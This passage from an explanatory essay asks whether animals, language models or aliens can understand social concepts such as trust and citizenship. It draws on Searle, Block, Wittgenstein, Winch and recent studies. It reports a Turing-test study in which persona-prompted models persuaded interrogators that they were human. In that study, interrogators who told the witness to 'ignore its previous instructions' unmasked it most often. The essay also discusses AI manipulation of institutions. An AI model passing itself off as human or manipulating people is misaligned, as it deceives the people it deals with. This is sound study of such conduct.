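# Whether non-human minds can understand human social concepts such as trust, ritual and citizenship

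## What does it mean to understand a social concept?

A social concept is a concept of something that exists only because people treat one another in certain ways. Examples include trust, ritual, citizenship, promises, insults and marriage. Children learn these concepts by growing up among people who already use them in daily life. Philosophers and scientists dispute whether a mind with a different history could understand them. A chimpanzee, a chatbot or an imagined alien might grasp what trust is, or it might only recognise the outward signs and respond suitably, and an observer may struggle to tell which.

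The question is older than computing. Hume and Darwin described the social instincts of animals as simpler versions of human social feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024) traces systematic experiments to a 1978 article in which the primatologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees attribute mental states to others. For AI systems, the philosophers Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, divide current opinion into three camps. "Anthropomorphisers" apply words such as "understanding" to AI freely, "deflationists" want only statistical or mathematical descriptions, and "indifferentists" think the question doesn't matter so long as the outputs are good. Much of that debate concerns subjects such as medicine, where what has to be understood, unlike trust, would exist regardless of what anyone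 thought of it.

Trust, ritual and citizenship differ in how far their rules are written down. A man going away for a fortnight trusts his neighbour with a spare key so that she can water the plants. He does not tell her to leave his letters alone, and he would feel awkward if he had to. A minute's silence for the dead at a war memorial is a ritual with a set form but very few written rules. Citizenship can bring duties that are set out in writing. In a country that draws its jurors from its citizens, a court can order a citizen to attend for jury service, and officials can punish her if she does not.

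### What makes a concept social

A minute's silence at a memorial is a tribute only because the people there take it as one, whereas water would be water even if no animal had ever drunk it. The same number of people sitting just as still and quiet in an examination hall would not be paying tribute. If one man at the memorial is silent because he has dozed off on his feet, most people would say that he has paid no respects, although his outward behaviour matches that of the woman next to him.

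In *Sixty-Five Years of an Idea*, an essay on the philosopher Peter Winch, Lagerspetz and Ahlskog contrast the study of people with physics. A physicist does not ask particles how they think of their own behaviour, but people have ideas of what their actions mean, and those ideas are a central reason why they perform them. A description of the memorial that didn't mention the dead would therefore leave out why people were standing there.

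The American philosopher John Searle (1995), in *The Construction of Social Reality*, offers a rough test for such features by asking whether they could exist if there had never been any human beings or other sentient beings. Mass and chemical composition could, but the silence as tribute could not. The test is too broad to pick out social concepts, because being a screwdriver, Searle's own favourite example, also depends on sentient beings, yet a hermit could have a screwdriver. A social concept further requires people to take up attitudes and conduct towards one another. Citizenship also rests on an institutional fact, one that holds because a community accepts it. Smith and Searle (2003), in an exchange about the book that is also titled *The Construction of Social Reality*, give the existence of Utah as an example of such a fact and contrast it with the existence of the planet Earth.

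Searle insists that a feature can depend on people's attitudes and still be a matter of fact. It is not merely his opinion, for example, that the object on his desk is a screwdriver. The same is true of social concepts, so a visitor who takes the crowd at the memorial for a queue is mistaken. Social concepts also carry standards, which is why a telephone ringing during the silence is an offence, or at least an embarrassment, when the same ringing in an empty field would be only a noise.

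Searle argues that a description of overt behaviour misses the structures that make dealings with money or property possible, which suggests that a non-human observer would need to do more than watch. But he also holds that people's attitudes are real features of those people. Even a god who looked on from outside the world, and so saw no screwdrivers, would see people treating certain objects as screwdrivers. An outsider therefore has something to find out, and the disagreement is over how it could do so.

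### Three grades of grasp

"Understanding" a social concept can mean several things. *Recognitional grasp* is the ability to tell instances of a concept from non-instances. *Functional grasp* is the ability to use the concept to predict, explain and act suitably in many situations. *Participant grasp* belongs to someone who is bound by what the concept requires, holds others to it and can be held to it by them.

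An observer with recognitional grasp can tell that leaving a spare key with a neighbour is an act of trust, while leaving it in a coded box for a plumber or giving it up to a burglar with a knife is not. An observer with functional grasp can also say what is likely to follow and why. It can predict that the owner will be upset to learn that the neighbour lent the key to her cousin, even though the cousin took nothing, and it can advise the neighbour to return the key before she moves house. The neighbour herself has participant grasp. She has obligations to the owner, who can reproach her if she reads his post. If he then tells the whole street that she is a thief, when she only read a postcard, she has grounds to complain about him.

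Researchers studying apes faced the distinction between recognitional and functional grasp long before anyone asked about chatbots. In an experiment that Brian Hare and colleagues published in 2000, a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee faced each other across an enclosure. Some food lay in the open, and some behind a barrier that hid it from the dominant animal. The subordinate got a small head start and reliably favoured the food its rival could not see. Hare's team concluded that chimpanzees know what others do and do not see. Sceptics such as Daniel Povinelli replied that the subordinate need only track a line from the rival's head or eyes to the food, without any notion of seeing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a standard forbidding all reliance on visible cues would be impossible to meet, because humans too can rely only on one another's behaviour.

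The psychologist Cecilia Heyes sketched a stricter test. An animal first wears two pairs of goggles with differently coloured frames and learns that it can see through one pair but not the other. The experimenter then checks whether it expects a companion wearing the see-through pair to be able to see. The frame colour has no natural link with looking, so the animal can't rely on an old habit of following gazes. Versions with coloured boxes for chimpanzees and peepholes for ravens gave positive results, though some sceptics still do not accept them. The philosopher Cameron Buckner draws on the dispute to propose that a mind represents a hidden state such as seeing, and not only its familiar signs, if it can keep learning to use new cues as evidence for that state.

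That criterion also works well for social concepts. Someone who grasps the point of the key should be able to handle stories in which a door code, a password or the name of a person in hiding takes its place. A system that judges every story about keys correctly but misjudges stories about passwords has only a recognitional grasp of one familiar scene.

The real dispute is about participant grasp. Queloz and Beckmann list the main philosophical accounts of understanding. On causal accounts, to understand something is to grasp what would happen if things were different. On others, it is to master the reasons why something is so, to see how its parts fit together, or to bring many cases under one rule. All of these accounts fit functional grasp fairly well, and as Queloz and Beckmann summarise them, none requires the person who understands to be bound by anything. That seems right for diseases,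 since a doctor can understand measles without having had it, but it is less obvious for trust. Perhaps someone who had never been let down, and whom nobody could reproach, would know a great deal about trust and still not grasp what it is. Those who think so often appeal to what Wittgenstein called a form of life, the shared activities and reactions against which words have their use. Their opponents can reply that historians explain duels very well without being obliged to fight them.

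The three grades are a way to sort claims, and they do not settle whether real understanding needs participant grasp. That question is in dispute, so the definitions should not assume an answer. The division is useful because the grades usually occur together in adult humans. A neighbour who can explain why it would be wrong to lend the key to someone else can nearly always be blamed for doing so. Queloz and Beckmann make a similar point about abilities in general. If a person can explain something, it is fairly safe to infer that they can also predict or diagnose it, but the same inference is hazardous with language models. Each grade therefore needs separate evidence in minds unlike ours.

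### Consciousness, status and trustworthiness

People often confuse the question of whether a mind understands with the question of whether it is conscious, that is, whether it has any experience at all. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) treats the two under separate headings. Searle, however, holds that a state of mind can be about something only if it is at least in principle accessible to consciousness. If he is right, a system that could never be conscious has no beliefs about keys or neighbours and understands nothing, however well it performs. Even so, recognitional and functional grasp, as defined above, are abilities, and experimenters can test for abilities without first settling what consciousness is. Participant grasp is harder to separate from consciousness, because it is uncertain whether one can really hold a being to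 anything if blame does not matter to it.

Having a social status is different from understanding it. An infant can be a citizen without understanding citizenship, while a foreign scholar may understand a country's citizenship law better than most of its citizens do. Searle describes ordering a beer in a Paris café whose owner is subject to a thousand regulations that Searle knows nothing about, and where the customer has to pay only the listed price even if he never sees the list. People can have such rights and duties without understanding them. Similarly, a parliament that declared an AI system a citizen would change the system's legal position but not its understanding. Participant grasp therefore requires more than having a status.

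Understanding trust does not make someone trustworthy. A con artist understands trust very well and uses that understanding to deceive people. Queloz and Beckmann argue that people need the concept of understanding to decide when to trust an AI system, but they mean trusting its output. A doctor may have good grounds to believe a model's diagnosis if the processes inside the model track how the disease works, whether or not the model is the kind of thing that could betray her.

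### Animals, AI systems and aliens

Different kinds of non-human minds share different parts of human life. Social animals, like people, have bodies and live in groups, and some species also have play, local customs and consolation. Ravens, for example, will sit beside a companion and preen it after a fierce fight. Current AI systems share the vast record of text and images that people have produced, but they have no childhood, household or country. Hypothetical aliens share whatever we imagine them sharing, which makes them useful for asking which part of human life matters for understanding a social concept.

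Most of the recent argument concerns language models, AI systems that developers train on large bodies of text to continue it. The text first goes through a program that cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a run of tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next one. After "the cat sat on the", to take an example from Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, the answer that training favours is "mat". A training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that fix how it responds, so as to raise the total

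Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where uᵢ is the token that really came next, the k tokens before it are the context, and Θ stands for the parameters. The more probability the model gave to what people actually wrote, the higher the total. Developers repeat this over as many as trillions of tokens. The exercise sounds narrow, but continuing text well takes in a good deal else. Schüle's other examples include supplying the capital of France and the French for "sea otter".

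Developers then usually train the model further, first on instructions paired with good answers and then on preferences. In preference tuning, people or another model judge which of several answers is better, and training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the purpose of this step as getting models to behave in socially acceptable ways. Because training has rewarded replies that sound suitable, a tactful reply about the neighbour and the key is, on its own, weak evidence of which grade of understanding the model has.

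### Power over institutions

Developers now connect language models to software that lets them browse the web, run programs and carry out long tasks, so the models can affect the offices, courts and companies that people run. All of these institutions depend on what people accept. A jury summons is a sheet of paper that brings people to court because clerks, employers and jurors treat it as binding. A forged summons would have the same effect if everybody accepted it.

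The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, includes manipulation and threats to human autonomy among the risks it covers. Manipulation means getting people or institutions to do something by bypassing or exploiting their judgement. How much a gap in understanding would limit these risks depends on which grade of grasp manipulation requires. If it requires participant grasp, a mind outside human life is at a disadvantage, which gives people some protection that nobody had to build. If functional grasp is enough, that protection disappears, because such a mind could work out what the neighbour, the mourners and the juror will each do, while nobody could hold it to any obligation in return.

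## What separates mastering a concept from performing well with it?

A teacher can judge whether a pupil has mastered a concept only by what the pupil says and does. This usually works with people, since a pupil who can define a metaphor, find one in a poem and write a new one almost certainly understands what a metaphor is. Decades before language models existed, philosophers asked whether the same inference holds for machines. John Searle and Ned Block each described a machine that would answer every question well and, in their view, understand nothing.

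### The Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) begins with a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. Readers infer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so. Schank's program could draw the same conclusion because it stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the story.

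To test the claim, Searle imagined himself alone in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a rulebook in English. When characters come in, he uses the rules, which identify characters only by their shape, to choose which ones to hand out. With good enough rules, his answers would match those of a native speaker, yet he would understand no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding, because a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks in the room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Chinese Room Argument* separates this narrow conclusion from a broader one, that the human mind is not a computer-like system. Only the narrow conclusion bears on whether a chatbot could understand trust.

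Suppose someone passes Searle a question, in Chinese, about whether the neighbour may lend the spare key to her cousin. Following the rules, he hands out the characters for "Not without asking the owner", which is sound advice. Searle knows what trust between neighbours is, but he has no idea that these characters have anything to do with it. The room therefore lacks knowledge of what the symbols are about. A person can have that knowledge without participant grasp, as the historian of duels does.

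The best-known answer, the systems reply, holds that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored characters, and that the whole system understands Chinese. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains that, on this view, the example wrongly focuses on the man instead of the system. Searle responds that the man could memorise everything, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand any Chinese.

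A defender can say that the man's head now holds two largely separate systems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle rejects this as well, saying that the English system knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. But this assumes the point at issue, because if there were a second system in his head, the English-speaking man would not be a reliable judge of what it understood. Searle accuses his opponents of the same mistake, and his complaint is equally fair. Their only ground for believing in a second system that understands is that the answers are good, and the two sides disagree about whether good answers are enough.

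Searle thought that non-humans could understand things. He held that animals have mental states because of what their brains do, and that a machine with the same causal powers as a brain could have them too. On his view, a chimpanzee is a candidate for understanding but a program is not, however either behaves. But he gave no test for those causal powers, so his argument offers little help in judging whether an alien whose body works differently could understand.

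### Block's look-up table

Block's argument starts from the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine and tries to tell which is which. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a hypothetical machine that is little more than a list of every sensible conversation that would fit into an hour, written down in advance by programmers. The computer scientist John McCarthy had mentioned the idea in passing in 1956, but Block worked it out in detail. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that opens with it and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines so far, and it continues this way until the hour is up.

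Block's machine would do as well as a person, but it only plays back stored replies, like a jukebox, and any tact in them comes from the programmers. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. His argument is more modest than Searle's because it rules out only one way of producing good answers, and leaves open the possibility that another program might produce them in a way that counts as understanding.

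Block was making a point about what intelligence is, so his machine only has to be possible in principle. He accepted that it was not feasible. If the judge makes thirty remarks in the hour and has only 1,000 sensible choices each time, the number of branches is 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Feasibility matters a great deal, however, when judging a real system. The largest version of Llama 3.1, a language model Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. It cannot hold a list of all sensible conversations, so it has to construct most of its replies from regularities it picked up in training. *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines* (Van Dijk, 2025) points to evidence about what some of these regularities are. In a chapter first published in 2023, Van Dijk and his co-authors describe studies which found that earlier models represented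 the grammatical structure of sentences and relations between the meanings of words. Nobody had trained the models on either directly, and both emerged as the models got better at predicting words.

This rules out a complete list but not a partial one. A model might store the most common exchanges about keys and neighbours and rely on crude cues, such as the word "stole", for the rest. Researchers can check for this in two ways, which Schüle compares to questioning a black box and opening it. Opening the box would answer Block's worry most directly, but Schüle observes that the technical studies that do so seldom address notions like understanding. Most of the evidence therefore comes from questions and answers.

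### Comprehension by degrees

Searle agreed that understanding has degrees. He understood English well, French less well and German even less. But he said that his car, his adding machine and every programmed computer understood nothing. The philosopher Daniel Dennett denied that there was a sharp line between some understanding and none.

Dennett describes simple systems as having "competence without comprehension". Termites build elaborate mounds although no termite has a plan of one, and a calculator adds correctly without any notion of what a number is. In Dennett's view, comprehension is built out of competences rather than added to them as a separate ingredient, so it can develop gradually. One of his examples is a young child who says that her father is a doctor. She may know that he helps people who are ill but know nothing of degrees or licences. Dennett would say that she sort of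 understands, and he thought there was no particular day on which she would begin to understand fully.

The example suits social concepts because being a doctor depends on what other people recognise. A four-year-old can likewise know that a borrowed key has to be given back without seeing why it would be wrong to lend it to someone else. Searle could answer that the child at least knows what the words are about, and that no amount of symbol matching produces such knowledge. Dennett replied to the Chinese room argument that it is convincing only because it obscures how much the program would have to do. To answer as a native speaker does, the program would need vast knowledge about the world and about its own answers, and once we picture that, it is much less obvious that nothing in the room understands.

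Dennett's account doesn't tell an observer which competences matter most. Van Dijk and his co-authors draw on Dennett to offer a pragmatic answer, asking when it would be reasonable to attribute understanding to a language model in order to predict its behaviour. People can't see one another's understanding, but they attribute it to each other for the same purpose, because it lets them predict behaviour without knowing anything about the underlying machinery. On this approach, the attribution has to help us predict what the model will do. If we say that a model understands what lending a key involves, and it then makes a mistake that no person with that understanding would make, we have predicted badly.

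### Answers to new questions

Philosophers who study knowledge often say that understanding requires a grasp of how things depend on one another, as well as knowledge of the facts. The philosopher of science James Woodward holds that a good explanation lets us say what would have happened if things had been different. The philosopher Alison Hills holds that a person who understands why something is wrong can explain it in her own words and reach the right conclusion about a similar case where the reasons differ.

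Take the neighbour who lent the spare key to her cousin. An observer who has only learned that owners get upset when this happens can predict the usual outcome. One who understands why it was wrong can also say what would change under other conditions:

- If the owner had told her that anyone in her family could use the key, lending it would have been fine.
- If the owner never found out, he would not be upset, but she would still have let him down.
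- If the cousin had needed to get in because water was pouring through the ceiling, most owners would be grateful.
- If she had lent out her own key instead of his, he would have nothing to complain about.

These answers depend on two different kinds of things. Whether the owner is upset depends on what he finds out, which is a matter of cause and effect, but whether she let him down depends on what he had agreed to, which a discovery doesn't change. An observer who confuses the two will conclude that secret lending is harmless. A doctor who studies measles doesn't face this complication, because the disease has causes but doesn't depend on any agreement.

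Block's machine would pass this test too, since its list contains every question the judge could ask. The test works in practice only because no real system has such a list. It also requires new questions, which are hard to find for language models because a model's training data may include thousands of stories about neighbours and keys. A better question combines familiar elements in a way that no one is likely to have written about. Good answers to many such questions would be strong evidence of functional grasp, though not of participant grasp.

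### Passing for human

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran Turing's test with several language models, having released the first results in 2025. In each round, an interrogator held two text conversations side by side for five minutes, one with a person and one with an AI system, and then had to choose which was the person. The "win rate" is the share of rounds in which the interrogator chose the AI as the person, so a system indistinguishable from a human would score about 50%. The researchers recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, an online platform for research studies, and analysed 1,023 rounds.

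Jones and Bergen told the models to convince the interrogator that they were human. In some rounds, they also gave the models the persona of a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. With the persona, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 won 73% of its rounds and Llama 3.1 won 56%. Without it, they won 36% and 38%. The older GPT-4o, tested only without the persona, won 21%, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won 23%. When Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 15-minute conversations, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1, both with the persona, won 59% and 56% of their rounds, while ELIZA won 17%.

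ELIZA's low scores show that interrogators were not simply guessing. A win rate well above 50% is harder to interpret, since GPT-4.5 can hardly be more human than a person is. Jones and Bergen argue that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of people, or departs from the interrogator's idea of AI. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI. Jones and Bergen also suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if coached to play an introverted 19-year-old.

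The interrogators' questions are as informative about social understanding as the scores. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences in half. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen point out that the training text contains many descriptions of experiences such as being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so a model can easily imitate an answer. People would naturally ask about these experiences to find out whether a system has ever lived among people, but the answers hardly help. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. Few of them tried this, though, and those who did may have been better judges anyway.

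The undergraduates were somewhat more accurate than the Prolific workers. Jones and Bergen suggest that a shared background may have helped, because the undergraduates could ask fellow students about campus lunch spots or the latest slang. Any benefit was small, since they still picked GPT-4.5 over a real fellow student 69% of the time.

Some of the social skill may have come from the researchers, who wrote the persona that made the models convincing. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a report on the study, Bergen said the models can appear human-like but are perhaps less able to work out how to do so. Jones and Bergen don't think the use of a persona undermines the result, because every AI system needs some instructions and developers could train the same behaviour into a model. They also argue that superficial tricks can't be the whole explanation, since a winning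 system has to beat a real person in direct comparison.

The result is good evidence that these models could pass as people in short conversations with strangers, but weak evidence about their grasp of any particular concept. The five-minute conversations had a median length of eight messages, which leaves room for about four questions. An interrogator who asked only about hobbies and the weather would learn nothing about how the witness would reason about a promise. Sociologists have used a similar imitation game to test whether outsiders have picked up a group's expertise, but in their version the judges belong to the group and ask about that expertise.

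### Potemkin understanding

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that an examination can be a valid test of a concept for people but not for machines, even when its questions are chosen to expose mistakes. The name comes from Potemkin villages, elaborate façades with nothing behind them. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, then fills a gap in a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme. When they ask about the word, it correctly says that it doesn't rhyme. They hold that no human misunderstanding would produce this combination of answers.

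The argument has a simple mathematical form. Let X be the set of all pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An *interpretation* is a function f that labels each piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). There is one correct interpretation, f*. People can misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Fₕ is the set of all interpretations that people actually have, including the correct one.

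A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions that a person can answer entirely correctly only by interpreting the concept correctly. An examiner testing a person therefore needs to ask only those questions. But if a language model can interpret the concept in ways that no person does, it could answer every keystone question correctly and still misunderstand the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, and each case that the model then gets wrong is a *potemkin*. They show that keystones are valid for models if models and people have the same set of possible interpretations. It would be enough for every misunderstanding that a model could have to be one that people also have.

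Suppose someone has a spare key so they can water the owner's plants, and people misunderstand what counts as a breach of the owner's trust in only two ways. Some think nothing less than theft is a breach, and others think doing anything except watering the plants is one.

| Interpretation | Lends the key to a cousin | Goes in because she sees smoke | Tells a cousin the owner's door code |
|---|---|---|---|
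| Correct | breach | no breach | breach |
| Human error: only theft counts | no breach | no breach | no breach |
| Human error: anything but watering counts | breach | breach | breach |
| Machine error: only keys count | breach | no breach | no breach |

The cousin and smoke cases together test whether a person understands the concept, because someone who judges both correctly can't be making either of the errors people make. A machine that has tied the whole concept to keys also judges both correctly, but gets the door code case wrong. An examiner who had only taught people would see no reason to ask about the door code.

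To measure how often this happens, the researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as the slant rhyme, the dominant strategy and the sunk cost fallacy. They used a definition as the keystone, assuming that a person who can define a concept clearly can also use it. Each model then had to say whether examples fitted the concept, produce examples on request, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit. The right answers came from the researchers, economics PhD students, behavioural scientists or an automatic check, depending on the subject. The paper reports 3,159 labelled data points, but the counts for the separate tasks in its text add up to 3,269.

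The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The *potemkin rate* is the share of later questions that a model got wrong about concepts it had defined correctly. For classification, this share is doubled so that 1 represents random guessing between yes and no. The rate averaged 0.55 for classifying examples, 0.40 for producing them and 0.40 for editing them. Classification therefore had the fewest errors despite its higher rate, since the models got about 27.5% of answers wrong, compared with 50% for random guessing. Results varied considerably between models. When asked to produce an example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 23% of the time and Qwen2-VL failed 62% of the time.

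A model can repeat a definition from its training text, much as a pupil can learn one by heart, so a correct definition may be a poor test of understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore also required several correct classifications before they counted a concept as passed. Performance on further examples improved only modestly. This result is the strongest part of their case, because a teacher who saw a correct definition and several correct uses would normally stop testing the pupil.

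The researchers' assumption about people is weaker. They did not give the same tasks to humans, and relied instead on examples of mistakes that, in their judgement, no one who understood the concept would make. Many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy might still misjudge some of the online forum posts that the models had to classify. The formal definition also doesn't allow for ordinary slips, because one wrong answer means that f is not f*. Van Dijk and his co-authors warn against this double standard, since people make reasoning errors all the time and nobody concludes from them that humans can't think.

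Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether the models were consistently mistaken or contradicted themselves. They had a model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether what it had produced was an example. On a scale where 1 again means chance, the incoherence score was 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.04 for DeepSeek-R1, so they contradicted themselves in about 32% and 2% of cases, respectively. Yet DeepSeek-R1 got about 23.5% of classifications wrong. Self-contradiction may explain many of GPT-4o's errors, but DeepSeek-R1 seems to have had fairly stable ideas that were sometimes wrong.

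In a further experiment, the models wrote their own questions. Each model first answered a question from MMLU, a large collection of examination questions, and if it was right, it wrote and answered five related ones. The same model then graded the answers. One question was how two people are related if the grandfather of one's father and the grandfather of the other's mother were brothers. Claude correctly answered that they are third cousins, then marked the answer wrong. On average, 31% of grades differed from what they should have been, which gives a rate of 0.62 after the same doubling. The researchers call this a lower bound, since a model may also approve its own mistakes. But a mistake in counting generations would raise the figure just as a confused idea of cousinhood would.

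These figures describe models from 2024 and early 2025 that have since been replaced, so they don't show how often a current model would fail. The test also didn't include trust, citizenship or any other concept that rests on what a community accepts. Rhyme may be especially hard for a language model, which receives tokens and never hears a sound, whereas trust doesn't depend on sound and people have written about it at length. Scores for predicting which behaviour people will find appropriate come closer to social concepts, but the argument about keystones applies to them too. A model that agrees with people about a thousand familiar situations may have their concept, or it may have one that differs only in situations nobody thought to include.

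## Can a practice be understood by someone who does not share in it?

The machine that tied breaches of trust to keys gave answers that fitted the right rule and a wrong one equally well until the door code came up. The Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein found that the same difficulty arises in teaching people. The argument that understanding a practice requires sharing in it begins with his discussion of this difficulty in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953).

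### Going on in the same way

Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to write out the even numbers. The pupil writes them correctly up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil sincerely replies that he went on in the same way. The teacher can tell him to always add two, but he may take this to mean adding two up to 1,000 and four after that. He could misread any further instruction as well.

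The American philosopher Saul Kripke sharpened the problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) with an invented operation called "quus", written here as ⊕:

x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 has given answers that fit both addition and quus. Kripke asks what makes it true that this person meant addition all along, so that the right answer to 68 + 57 is 125 and not 5. Past answers don't settle this, and neither does a formula in the person's head, since it could also have a deviant reading. The person may be disposed to say 125, but it doesn't follow that they ought to.

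Wittgenstein responded by giving up the search for a hidden fact inside the individual. Reasons run out at some point, and people then simply act as they were trained to. They show that they grasp a rule by what they do and what they treat as a mistake. They can do this together because they agree in what Wittgenstein called their form of life, which goes deeper than shared opinions. Kripke took this to mean that only a community can make an answer correct. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, two Oxford commentators, replied that Wittgenstein required only a regular practice, which a castaway could keep up alone. The dispute matters less for trust or citizenship than for arithmetic, because trust and citizenship already involve other people.

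Late in *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein remarks, "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." Shortly before this, he describes a traveller who has mastered the language of a strange country but still cannot understand its people. Even human beings who share a language can therefore fail to understand each other. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, interprets the lion remark similarly. A listener might match the lion's words to its actions, but Fenoglio thinks this would only project human categories onto the animal.

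Wittgenstein's remark that we could not understand a talking lion does not address whether the lion could understand us. The two questions may have different answers. We have no record of lion conversation, whereas a language model is trained on text that records an enormous amount of human conversation.

### What counts as the same action

The British philosopher Peter Winch applied Wittgenstein's point to the study of society in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958). He argued against John Stuart Mill's view that we understand an institution by observing regularities in people's behaviour and stating them as generalisations. To find a regularity, an observer has to decide when the same thing has happened twice. In a passage quoted in the blog essay *Winch's 1990 preface* (2014), Winch points out that a natural scientist can decide this by the rules of the science alone. A sociologist, however,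 studies people who have their own rules, and those rules determine what those people count as "doing the same kind of thing".

The essay compares a Muslim who washes before prayer with a surgeon who washes before an operation. They may make similar movements, but they follow different rules, and a wash that satisfies one set might fail the other. Winch took his example from the Gospel of Luke, where a Pharisee thanks God that he is better than other men and a tax collector asks for mercy. An observer has to know what prayer is to decide whether both are praying, and Winch held that this is a religious question that observation cannot answer.

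*Winch's 1990 preface* objects that a sociologist can choose to count any two things as the same. She might define hooliganism, count the cases and see whether they rise with unemployment, although few hooligans would describe themselves that way. Winch had partly allowed for this. Economists speak of "liquidity preference", a term most shopkeepers have never heard, but it makes sense only to someone who already understands money, cost and profit as shopkeepers do. An outsider may therefore use her own concepts if they rest on an understanding of the participants' concepts. Pettit (2000), in *Winch's double-edged idea of a social science*, finds Winch persuasive on how we understand individuals but thinks that he established none of his claims about regularities across a whole society.

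Winch also disagreed with the German sociologist Max Weber, who had made interpretive understanding, or *Verstehen*, central to sociology in *Economy and Society* (1922). An observer who sees a man swing an axe at a log can grasp directly that he is chopping wood. To explain why, she needs to know whether he is earning a wage, cutting firewood for himself or venting his anger. However convincing her explanation felt, Weber regarded it as a hypothesis until she had checked it against how people actually behave, with statistics where possible. He didn't think she had to have done the same thing herself, and wrote that one need not have been Caesar to understand Caesar.

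Winch replied that a wrong interpretation calls for a better interpretation, which statistics cannot supply. He wrote that someone could know precisely how probable the various Chinese words are without realising that they belonged to a language. Although this remark, made 22 years before Searle's Chinese room, sounds like a description of what a language model learns, it doesn't show that such a model understands nothing. Winch was thinking of something like a table of frequencies, and a language model has to rely on more than that.

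Gilbert Ryle, who had taught Winch at Oxford, supplied the best-known illustration of the general point. Two boys each close their right eyelid. One has a twitch, the other is winking at a friend, and a film would show no difference. A third boy imitates the wink to make fun of it, and he may have practised in front of a mirror. The American anthropologist Clifford Geertz used the example in his essay *Thick Description* (1973) to explain what ethnographers do. A "thin" description records only that eyelids moved, while a "thick" one identifies a wink, a parody or a rehearsal, which requires knowing the code the boys are using. Geertz added that the code is public, so an outsider can learn it, and he denied that anthropologists are trying to become natives or to mimic them.

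The argument from these texts has five steps:

1. Any finite set of examples fits more than one rule.
2. A way of continuing is correct or incorrect only within a practice of acting, teaching and correcting.
3. Social actions follow rules of this kind, so the participants' rules settle whether two actions are the same.
4. An observer who doesn't grasp those rules can't say what the participants are doing.
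5. Nobody can grasp the rules without sharing in the practice, or at least in the form of life around it.

Step 4 follows fairly well from the first three. Step 5, the one that would exclude a non-human mind, does not follow from step 4. Winch came close to step 5 when he wrote that a historian of religion must have some religious feeling to make sense of a religious movement, but having such feeling is far from belonging to the movement. Weber and Geertz both reject step 5 outright.

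### The poison oracle

Winch applied the argument to a real case in *Understanding a Primitive Society* (1964), an essay about the Azande of central Africa. He relied on the British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who had lived among them and published a classic study in 1937. The example became so familiar that Sharrock, in *Perennial arguments about intelligibility and rationality*, recalls a colleague protesting at followers of Wittgenstein who "endlessly witter on about the Azande".

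The Azande whom Evans-Pritchard knew blamed witchcraft for most misfortunes. When a granary collapsed, they knew that termites had eaten through its supports, and they used witchcraft to explain why the collapse had harmed someone. To find the witch, they agreed whether a chicken's death would mean yes or no, gave the chicken a substance called *benge*, and put a question to the oracle. They then checked the answer on a second chicken, with the meanings reversed. If the two answers conflicted, someone might say that the *benge* was bad or that witchcraft had interfered with the oracle. Evans-Pritchard used the oracle to run his own household during his stay and found it as satisfactory as any other method.

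He also noticed an apparent contradiction. The Azande held that sons inherit witchcraft from their fathers and that a post-mortem could reveal it in the body. Since the men of a clan are related through the male line, a few positive results in each clan ought to prove that every man is a witch, while a few negative ones ought to prove that nobody is. The Azande could follow this reasoning, but they took no theoretical interest in it and carried on as before.

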